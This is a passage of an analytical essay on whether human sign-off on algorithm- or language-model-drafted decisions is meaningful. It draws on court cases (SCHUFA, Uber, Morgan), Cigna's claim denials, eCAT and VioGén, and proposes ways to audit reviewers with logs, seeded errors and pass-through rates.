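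The word "solely" suggests that an organisation could easily avoid these duties by having someone sign whatever the machine produces. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

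The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) holds that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA, the credit agency, wouldn't owe the loan applicant an explanation, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

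A claimant could make the same argument about a drafted decision that officials nearly always sign, but the parallel isn't exact. An agency that runs its own drafting tool can explain both the draft and the decision, so the gap that troubled the judges is smaller. The evidence that banks relied on the score was also thin. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That finding is a kind of acceptance rate, so it doesn't show whether the banks also checked the applications themselves.

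### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what human reviewers had done when Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that software only flagged suspected fraud and that its risk team in Krakow then investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. It concluded that Uber hadn't shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

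A lower court had accepted the same review as genuine because the drivers didn't contest Uber's account of it (EU Law Analysis, 2021). Uber had described a thorough investigation by a specialised team (De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*). The appeal court overturned the finding, according to Turner (2023), a lawyer who had assisted the drivers' side. The outcome seems to have depended on what Uber could prove, so an agency that records only a name and a time for each sign-off would be in a weak position if a claimant challenged it.

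The ruling also disadvantaged people whose cases do get a real review, because the court limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and points out that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a claimant whose officer gave the draft a brief but real review could have less right to learn about the model than one whose officer signed without looking at it.

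In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically suspending or deactivating drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator that cooperated on the case, describes a complete absence of human intervention. Uber disputes this, denies ever having automated a permanent deactivation, and plans to appeal, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Because the Dutch authority found no human involvement, the case does little to settle how much review is enough.

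### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

The Act also made it easier to automate decisions. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026). But the ICO's draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), sets extra conditions for sensitive information, such as health records. It would therefore still matter in the disability appeal whether the officer's review was meaningful.

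The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, bases its test on whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter it". People who helped to configure the model don't count, because they did that work long before anyone applied. In the report's example, a manager's software marks job applicants red, amber or green. She is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Most employers it spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that these employers were using the tools to make decisions.

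EPIC, an American privacy group, has argued that ICO guidance leaves a "massive loophole" if a person can press a button while the software makes all the meaningful choices. The example of the red applicants closes that loophole in principle, but someone still has to discover that the manager only glanced at them. The guidance is also unfinished. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expects a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

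### The Morgan cases and American insurers

American courts have asked since the 1930s whether the official who signs an order has considered the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards challenged maximum rates set by the Secretary of Agriculture, saying he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary didn't have to attend the hearing, and his staff could sift and analyse the evidence, but he had to consider it himself.

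The Secretary then testified about how he had reached his decision. He had dipped into the bulky record, read the businesses' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and discussed proposed findings with his staff. In 1938, the Court struck down the order because he had adopted findings written by the government's side without giving the businesses a fair chance to answer them. But it refused to examine how closely he had read the record, saying courts shouldn't probe an official's mental processes. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said nobody should have questioned him about this.

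Later cases allow exceptions, such as when there is strong evidence of bad faith. But a claimant who merely suspects that an officer signed without reading will rarely get to question her. In Amsterdam, Uber had to show that its review was real, while an American court will usually presume that an official did her job properly. An agency doesn't need a court's permission to test its own reviewers by checking its records or running an audit.

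Some states have set more specific rules for health insurers. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by a company that sells software to insurers. The law requires a medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent judgment and can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation. A California law in force since 2025 requires a qualified clinician to make such decisions after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Both laws seem to rule out approving refusals in batches, but they are harder to enforce against a doctor who opens each file for a few seconds.

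### What review-time logs can rule out

A log can reveal how little time reviewers spend on each case, and the best-known example is the health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about a Cigna system called PXDX, which checks whether each claim is for a test or treatment that the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system sends the claim to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

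One denied claim was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because the man had no previous record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody had gone without care. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the figures. Two of its members later sued over the system, The Hospitalist reports.

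The number of denials limits how long each review could have taken, even without the average time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1,800 working hours a year, she had about 300 hours, which allows an average of at most nine seconds per claim if she did nothing else. Spending one minute on each would have taken her more than a year. The software was a simple matching system, not a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to any official whose agency knows how many drafts she signed.

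A log is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that one did. If an appeals officer signs a 750-word draft after 20 seconds, she can't have read it at a normal speed. If she signs after an hour, she may have studied the file or been away from her desk, as the warrants left open for hours in Utah suggest. A short review can be reasonable if the official already knows the case, as a Nevada referee who held the hearing would.

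Logs are more useful if they record which documents the officer opened and in what order. If she never opened page 112, she can't have weighed the specialist's letter, unless she had seen a copy elsewhere. If she opened the draft first and then only the pages it cited, she probably didn't look for omissions. The agency should also keep the exact draft and file she had at the time. Knight says most insurers can show that someone looked at a claim, but far fewer can show the data and rules behind the decision.

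A log becomes less reliable once officials know that it affects their appraisal. If the agency sets a minimum of ten minutes, some will leave the draft open for ten minutes while they do something else. The agency can reduce this problem by using the log to find cases for closer inspection, without setting a minimum time.

### Override rates by type of draft

The override rate is 100% minus the acceptance rate, so it is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many drafts are wrong. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports that the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show they had genuinely assessed its output.

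The overall override rate can hide cases that nobody checked. Suppose the manager in the ICO's example receives 40 green and 160 red applicants. She reads the green applications and rejects ten of them, but never changes a red result. Her override rate is 5% overall, 25% for green applicants and zero for red ones. A benefits agency should likewise calculate separate rates for drafts that award a benefit and drafts that refuse it, and for changes to the outcome and changes to the wording.

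Comparing officers is also useful if the agency assigns cases at random. If one officer changes 12% of outcomes and another changes 1% over a few hundred cases each, the difference is unlikely to come from the cases. At least one officer is changing too many or too few, although the rates alone don't show which.

An agency can learn more about how well officers review drafts when it discovers a past fault in the model. Suppose an update caused the tool to apply an out-of-date income limit for two weeks. If officers overrode 4% of drafts before the update and still overrode 4% while a fifth of the drafts were wrong, they missed most of the mistakes. The agency can check the faulty drafts to count how many the officers caught. This is an accidental version of a seeded-error test, but real claimants received wrong decisions, which the agency also has to correct.

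Setting a target for the override rate would make the rate useless, because an officer who has to change 5% of drafts could meet the target by changing correct ones.

### Seeded errors and the margin around a catch rate

Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, because the agency knows which drafts are wrong. Biro's simulation planted four in drafts for physicians, and an agency can do the same for its own officials on a larger scale. Suppose it plants 60 and the reviewers find and correct 24. The catch rate is 24/60, or 40%, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

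1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 60) ≈ 0.124

The margin is about 12 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 28% to 52%. If 10% of the agency's real drafts are wrong, reviewers are missing errors in 4.8% to 7.2% of all cases. The agency would need about 240 seeded errors to halve the margin.

The formula assumes that the 60 results are independent. If six officers each saw the same ten errors, the real margin of error would probably be wider, because one obvious mistake or one careless officer would affect several results at once. The sample is also too small to judge individual officers, since one who found four errors out of ten could have a true catch rate between about 17% and 69%.

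The result depends on the kinds of error the agency plants. Suppose 30 of the 60 planted errors are visible mistakes, such as a wrong date, and 30 are omissions. Reviewers might catch 18 of the visible mistakes and six of the omissions, which gives the same 40% overall. If four-fifths of the errors in real drafts are omissions, reviewers would catch only 28% of errors in practice. The best errors to plant are therefore ones the model has actually made, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them.

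Planted errors should also be rare. If one draft in five contains one, reviewers will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than usual. Sixty errors among 3,000 drafts, or one in 50, would be much harder to notice, and ten officers reviewing 16 drafts a day would finish those drafts in about four weeks. The agency should also count how often reviewers reject or wrongly change correct drafts, since a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate.

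It is fair to tell staff that tests take place without saying when. This may make them more careful, which is good for claimants, but the measured catch rate will then apply only while testing continues.

### Keeping test cases away from real claimants

The safest test cases come from closed files. Staff copy a case that the agency decided long ago, change the identifying details, attach a draft containing a deliberate error, and give it to an officer who didn't handle the original case. Nobody is waiting for the result, so nobody can lose their benefit if the officer misses the error.

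The copy goes into the normal queue with a hidden marker. When the officer signs, the marker makes the system hold the decision, so no letter goes out and no payment changes. The officer then learns that the case was a test and what was wrong with the draft. Airport security software similarly adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards.

Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the test cases and confirm that the system has held every one. The payment system should also reject the test cases' numbers, in case the marker fails. The agency has to remove the test cases from its statistics and from any past rulings that the model uses, because a planted mistake in those rulings could reappear in a real claimant's draft.

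Planting errors in the drafts of live cases would be more realistic, but the risk is hard to justify. A software fault could cause a claimant to be wrongly refused. Even if the safeguards worked, the claimant would have to wait for another officer to decide the case properly.

### A second decision made without the draft

Seeded errors show how reviewers handle known mistakes, but not how many mistakes the real drafts contain. To estimate the number in real drafts, an agency can pick signed cases at random and ask a second official to decide each one from the file, without seeing the draft or the first decision. A quality checker who sees the draft may miss the same omission as the first reviewer.

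Officials also disagree with each other when there is no draft, so the agency needs a baseline and should not count every disagreement as an error. Suppose the second official reaches a different outcome from the signed decision in 30 of 200 cases, or 15%. If two officials working without drafts also disagree in 24 of the 200 cases, or 12%, most of the disagreement is probably normal. The law students who labelled cases for the Stanford court study disagreed about as often on one factual question.

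The 30 disagreements can still show whether the draft influenced the first official. The table gives invented results for 200 decisions to award or refuse a benefit.

| | Second decision matches the draft | Second decision differs from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed decision matches the draft** | 165 | 25 |
| **Signed decision differs from the draft** | 5 | 5 |

When two officials disagree about whether to award a benefit, exactly one of them agrees with the draft. If the draft had no influence, and the agency had assigned equally capable officials at random, the official who saw the draft would agree with it in about half of the 30 disputed cases. That official agreed with it in 25. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 tests.

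This is good evidence that the draft influenced the signed decisions, but not that it made them worse. The draft may have helped the first official notice something that the second one missed. A third official can settle which decision was right by reading the file and both sets of reasons, without knowing who saw the draft. If the signed decision was right in 20 of the 25 cases, the drafts were mostly helping, but if it was wrong in 20, the reviewers were giving up correct judgments or never forming them.

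The third official should also check a sample of the 165 cases in which everyone agreed, since the draft and both officials can make the same mistake. This check is especially important if the file is incomplete. For example, an asylum interview that ended before the claimant mentioned his cousin's threat will mislead all three officials.

The main drawback is the time required. At an average reading speed, one official would need about 490 hours to read 200 files of 140 pages each. The agency could read fewer files by choosing only refusals or other high-risk decisions, but the result would then apply only to those. The second official may also be more careful than usual because she knows that someone will compare her decision with another. In Nevada, she would have only a transcript of the hearing.

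### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight required of them. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make it seem safe to use a flawed algorithm and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its oversight works, and would then put both to public review.

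Uber's case supports part of this argument. Its review team persuaded one court that people had made the decisions, and the drivers had to appeal to show otherwise. An organisation can benefit legally from a signature that records no real decision, because passing the test of human involvement frees it from the duties that come with automated decisions. The appeals officer who missed the letter would probably also take the blame for a draft that somebody else's software wrote.

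But dropping the requirement wouldn't fix the drafts. Even a reviewer who misses most errors helps claimants if she corrects more errors than she adds. Reviewers can also do well, as the law students did when they caught most of the court assistant's wrong recommendations. The Uber drivers won partly because the law required real human involvement. Without that rule, a symbolic review wouldn't have weakened Uber's case.

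Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that require a person to sign but don't require anyone to check what the person adds. Before it launches a drafting tool, an agency can use closed cases to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, which would provide some of the evidence he asks for. The result wouldn't settle whether the agency should use the tool at all, because a tool could accurately apply an unfair rule, and reviewers could score very well by applying that rule correctly.

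Testing can also become another empty reassurance, as the quality programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. An outside body could reduce this risk by choosing which errors are planted in the drafts and publishing the results. The agency should also say in advance how low the catch rate would have to be for it to stop using the tool, because a poor result is easier to explain away once staff depend on the drafts.

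If reviewers fail the test, the agency can improve the review, withdraw the tool or treat the decisions as automated. Similarly, under the ICO's guidance, employers can either make human involvement meaningful for every applicant or apply the safeguards for automated decisions. Those safeguards include the right to have a person review the decision, and according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, that review can't be token either.

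## Whether authority passes to the people who design the drafts

Officers who catch most planted errors may still have little say over borderline cases, where an award and a refusal are both defensible. If someone rewrites the instructions and the model starts proposing refusals in those cases, careful officers may sign most of them. The people who wrote the instructions would then be setting policy. Public administration researchers debated a similar shift long before language models could write drafts.

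### Discretion at the front line and in the system

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that frontline officials make policy as well as carry it out. A law may reserve a benefit for people who can't work, but a welfare worker decides whether a particular applicant can. Over thousands of cases, her routines and shortcuts become the policy that applicants experience. Lipsky thought discretion was inevitable and came from coping with administrative dilemmas (Chang and Brewer, 2022), not mainly from officials pursuing their own preferences.

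Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argue that computers moved the power to decide cases away from the officials who handled them. In their main example, Dutch officials once decided student grants almost as they saw fit. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, a computer proposed each decision and officials "merely pressed a button" to accept it. After 1986, the computer made the decision and printed the result, and an official looked at the case only if the student objected.

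Bovens and Zouridis call an agency "screen-level" when officials work through a computer that largely determines the outcome, and "system-level" when staff no longer handle individual cases and mainly design and maintain systems. The designers then have the discretion, because they decide what vague terms in the law mean and which databases to connect. In the student grant system, the designers turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court later rejected their interpretation.

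The change also had benefits, since a computer isn't influenced by seeing who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But they limit their argument to large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of cases. A computer can easily apply a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, but it was much harder to write a decision tree for whether someone has a well-founded fear of persecution.

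### What a drafting model changes

A language model can draft a decision under a vague standard without anyone first defining every term. In the disability appeal, it can weigh the assessor's report against the specialist's letter for this woman. This returns discretion to the individual case, but the model now exercises it before the officer does.

The draft also reflects choices that other people made before the file arrived. A prompt (the written instructions to the model) for "inconsistencies in the claimant's account" will probably produce more sceptical drafts than one for the evidence on both sides. If a template has a heading for the assessor's report but none for other medical letters, those letters are easier to leave out. If the software passes only ten of the file's 140 pages to the model, page 112 may not be among them. A new version of the model from the supplier can also give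 the same documents different weight, even if the agency keeps its prompt and template the same.

The designer of a decision tree can trace what it will do with a given set of facts, but a prompt writer can't do the same for a model. She might ask for shorter drafts to save officers time and get drafts that mention fewer doctors. If refusals rise as a result, she has changed the outcome of cases without intending to or knowing it. So the idea that authority passes to designers is only partly right for drafting models. The designers of the Dutch grant system had at least chosen how to interpret the travel rules, and a court could examine and reject their interpretation.

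### The screens and explanations in eCAT

In the US, state agency examiners make the first decision on a Social Security disability claim, before any hearing with a judge. From 2007, some of them used an earlier drafting tool without a language model, the Social Security Administration (SSA)'s Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes how eCAT took examiners through SSA's five-step test for disability. Their answers determined what they saw next, so an examiner who entered that a claimant was working got a series of questions about work. The tool then produced an explanation of the reasons for allowing or denying the claim.

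eCAT's required steps seem to have changed what examiners wrote. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) examined whether examiners had addressed four policy issues, such as how much weight to give a doctor's opinion. It found 11 failures to do so, all in claims decided without eCAT. It didn't check whether examiners had addressed the issues correctly.

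Outcomes also differed. The table shows separate samples of first decisions and appeals, so the appeals are not from the claimants in the upper rows.

| | With eCAT | Without eCAT |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions sampled | 366 | 134 |
| Allowed at first decision | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Average time to first decision | 81 days | 72 days |
| Appeals sampled | 331 | 169 |
| Allowed on appeal | 73.4% | 65.1% |
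| Average time to appeal decision | 297 days | 400 days |

A gap as large as the one in first decisions would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But examiners weren't assigned to eCAT at random, and the investigators didn't record the examiners' experience. Experienced examiners at one agency didn't have to use the tool, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The figures therefore can't show that eCAT caused more refusals.

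The inspector general welcomed the lower rate because it was closer to the national average of 35.7%, and treated this as a sign of consistent policy. But an examiner could also move closer to the average by refusing people who qualify. The appeal figures would fit that explanation, since judges allowed more of the claims that had gone through eCAT. They are weaker evidence, because a gap that large would arise by chance just over 5% of the time and most of the appeals came from two states. An earlier SSA study at one state agency found no significant change in the quality of decisions.

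The generated explanations also influenced people who handled the cases later. The investigators asked 75 judges and attorneys who decide appeals for their views, and 52 replied. One wrote that judges now gave more weight to the examiners' opinions because each came with a reasoned explanation. Another complained that the "cookie-cutter approach" made it too easy to give quick answers without much comment.

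A third found it hard to tell whether a medical assessment in the explanation came from a doctor or an examiner. The distinction mattered because a judge had to consider a doctor's assessment as a medical opinion but could give no weight to an examiner's. The document's design had obscured something the judge needed to know, even though no one had changed the rule.

### The rule that eCAT blocked

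Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the SSA also used eCAT to change how the law worked. He cites an internal message about version 9.0, which stopped examiners from letting rule 204.00 "direct" a decision. The agency made this change in the software without amending the regulation.

The rule applies at the last of the five steps, where the examiner decides whether the claimant could do other work. Published tables combine the claimant's physical capacity with age, education and work experience. If the facts match a row exactly, that row determines the outcome, and the examiner doesn't have to decide separately whether suitable jobs exist. Rule 204.00 is outside the tables and involves limitations unrelated to strength, such as anxiety or poor eyesight.

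The agency's manual supports the block. According to the Social Security Administration's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), rule 204.00 "never directs a determination", and examiners may use it only as a framework for their own reasoning. In the agency's examples in *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024), a 35-year-old who had washed dishes and needed constant prompting should get benefits, but a 30-year-old former shop clerk who can work with colleagues and is too anxious to deal with the public should not.

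The software therefore seems to have enforced a written policy and, by doing so, left a judgment to the examiner. The internal message's number suggests that it dates from 2014. The manual pages are from 2016 and 2024, so they can't prove that the policy was the same when the software changed, but they cite rulings from the 1980s, which suggests that the policy was older than the block.

Talbert worries more broadly that if software closes off a line of reasoning, the official explanation will omit it and a court won't know that anything is missing. This could happen, but examiners using eCAT could also add reasons in their own words. The Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)* mentions text boxes in eCAT for issues such as a claimant who is close to an age limit. A note added to the document in September 2024 says eCAT no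 longer exists, although Talbert describes it as mandatory in 2026.

Talbert gives a stronger example from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. He cites a study estimating that this halved releases. Anyone who saw the old and new lists of options could spot that change. A drafting model could stop proposing release in most cases while release remained an option, and the agency would have to count how many drafts proposed it to notice.

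### Measuring how much of a change survives review

An agency can measure how far control has moved by changing the drafts and seeing how much of the change reaches the signed decisions:

pass-through = change in signed refusals ÷ change in proposed refusals

If a new prompt adds five proposed refusals per 100 cases and officers sign four more refusals than before, the pass-through is 4/5, or 80%.

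Comparing one month with the next could be misleading, because the cases may also have changed. Running both prompts on the same closed files would be better. Suppose an agency does this with 4,000 files, and the two drafts propose the same outcome in 3,800. In the other 200, the old prompt's draft proposes an award and the new prompt's draft proposes a refusal. The agency gives each of these 200 files to an officer with one of its two drafts, picked at random, so that 100 officers see each kind.

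Suppose 88 of the 100 officers who see a proposed refusal sign a refusal, as do eight of the 100 who see a proposed award. The pass-through is 88% − 8%, or 80%, with a margin of error of about eight points. For roughly four in five of these claimants, the outcome depends on which prompt the agency used. The agency could not learn this from the officers' acceptance rates, 88% and 92%, or from staff approval of drafts, the measure in Nevada's contract.

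Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a net figure. If the new prompt turns nine awards per 100 cases into refusals and four refusals into awards, proposed refusals rise by five. If officers sign eight of the new refusals and all four of the new awards, signed refusals rise by four. The net pass-through is 80%, but officers sign 12 of the 13 changed outcomes, or 92%.

High pass-through isn't necessarily bad. If the old prompt ignored specialists' letters and the new one includes them, the agency should want officers to sign the better drafts. It can test the officers' judgment by making two changes, one that improves the drafts and one that adds a known flaw. If 80% of the improvements and 80% of the flaws get through, whoever writes the prompt controls most of those outcomes. If 90% of the improvements get through but only 20% of the flaws, the officers have kept much of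 their authority. The agency could meet the legal tests of human involvement in either case.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Two older scoring systems became well known because officials rarely changed their results. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from a questionnaire, and a clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100.

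In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the law itself should have specified what data the system used, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government abolished the profiling in 2019. The tribunal's objection was about who had the authority to design the system, so it would have applied even if clerks had changed half of the profiles.

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a partner or former partner will attack her again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a group that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the system's rating in about 95% of cases. In January 2025 the Interior Ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest rating, used for cases with no appreciable risk.

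These rates don't show that authority had moved to the designers. The results may have been mostly right, and officials may also have influenced them in ways the rates don't capture. A Polish clerk who wanted a different profile could get the computer to produce it by wording an interview question differently. In Spain, officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so an officer who thought a rating too high would still be counted as agreeing with it.

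Low override rates do limit how much of a change officials can offset, as long as the rates stay low. Suppose officials override no more than 1% of results both before and after an update that adds five refusals per 100 cases. Their overrides could cancel at most two of the five, so the pass-through must be at least 60%. But officials who rarely override good results might override more often if an update made the results worse. The Polish and Spanish rates can't rule this out, because they only show how officials responded to the results they received.

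### Guidance, workarounds and managers

Sceptics can reply that agencies have always steered their officials. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), for example, the agency published its tables for disability claims in 1979 to make decisions more consistent. A prompt that only repeats published guidance may take little further discretion from officers. But a claimant's lawyer can read the tables and argue that her client doesn't fit a row, while an agency may keep its prompt secret and change it overnight. An officer must also apply the tables to each claimant herself, whereas a draft arrives with the guidance already applied and the reasons written.

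Officials can also work around a tool. At one state agency, the eCAT team trained only one of four offices. The other three told the SSA Office of the Inspector General that most of their examiners decided each claim first and filled in eCAT afterwards. These examiners kept control of the outcome and protected themselves from anchoring, but the explanations in eCAT didn't always include their full reasons. The inspector general treated this as incorrect use, and the agency planned more training.

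A drafting model leaves less room for this kind of workaround, because it can take its facts straight from the file instead of from an examiner's answers. An officer might still choose which documents to include, or ask for new drafts until she gets one she agrees with. Either would be real discretion, but she can use it only if she knows what outcome she wants before reading the first draft.

The last objection is that managers can take control back. The SSA held an annual meeting for eCAT users and let them help choose improvements through an online tool called IdeaCAT. Nevada held back its drafting tool when tests went badly, and Poland abolished its profiles. A transfer of authority therefore needn't be permanent. But in these examples managers and governments changed the system, which is different from an officer deciding the case in front of her. Managers can also correct a harmful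 change only if they notice it, and they could easily attribute a rise in refusals after a supplier's update to a change in the claims.

### Who answers for a prompt

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame can stay with a person after control has moved elsewhere. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

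Elish bases her argument on a few accidents, so it explains how blame can fall on the wrong person better than it shows how often this happens. One eCAT user showed a hint of the same tendency to blame people, telling the inspector general that only human error caused incorrect decisions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the influence that eCAT's questions and layout had on what examiners considered.

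In the disability appeal, the officer deserves some of the blame for missing the specialist's letter if she had time to look through the file and didn't. But if the agency gave her 15 minutes and the model's prompt favoured assessors' reports, the people who set the time limit and approved the prompt had more control over the result than she did. If 30 officers miss similar letters in the same month, disciplining each of them won't change the prompt.

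An appeal won't necessarily fix the prompt either. A court can reject a design choice through a single case, as one did with Dutch travel expenses, but that choice was a fixed interpretation applied to everyone. If a prompt tends to produce sceptical descriptions of claimants, each one may look like an ordinary judgment, and the tendency may become visible only across hundreds of decisions. Bovens and Zouridis therefore treat designers' power as mainly a question of political control and accountability.

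Talbert proposes that agencies disclose the main features that structure decisions. He also proposes that they consider consulting the public on major changes to a tool if officials must use it, it limits lawful lines of reasoning, and its output enters the official record. A drafting prompt could meet all three conditions. But agencies may adjust prompts every week, and a consultation lasting months would delay corrections as well as harmful changes. An agency could instead test each new prompt on closed files and consult the public only when signed outcomes change by more than a limit it has announced in advance.

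Someone also has to answer for each version. The agency could name a senior official to approve the prompt, and record with each decision which versions of the prompt and model produced the draft. When an officer or a court finds a mistake, staff could then trace other claimants whose drafts came from the same version. The official would have to explain why the agency adopted that version, and the officer would answer for mistakes she could reasonably have found in the time she had.

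Responsibility for a supplier's update is harder to assign, because perhaps nobody at the agency intended any change. The agency can reduce this problem with a contract that keeps the model fixed until staff have tested the new version. If the agency lets updates through untested, the official who accepted that arrangement should answer for the results, because she, unlike the officer who signs the drafts, could have prevented them.
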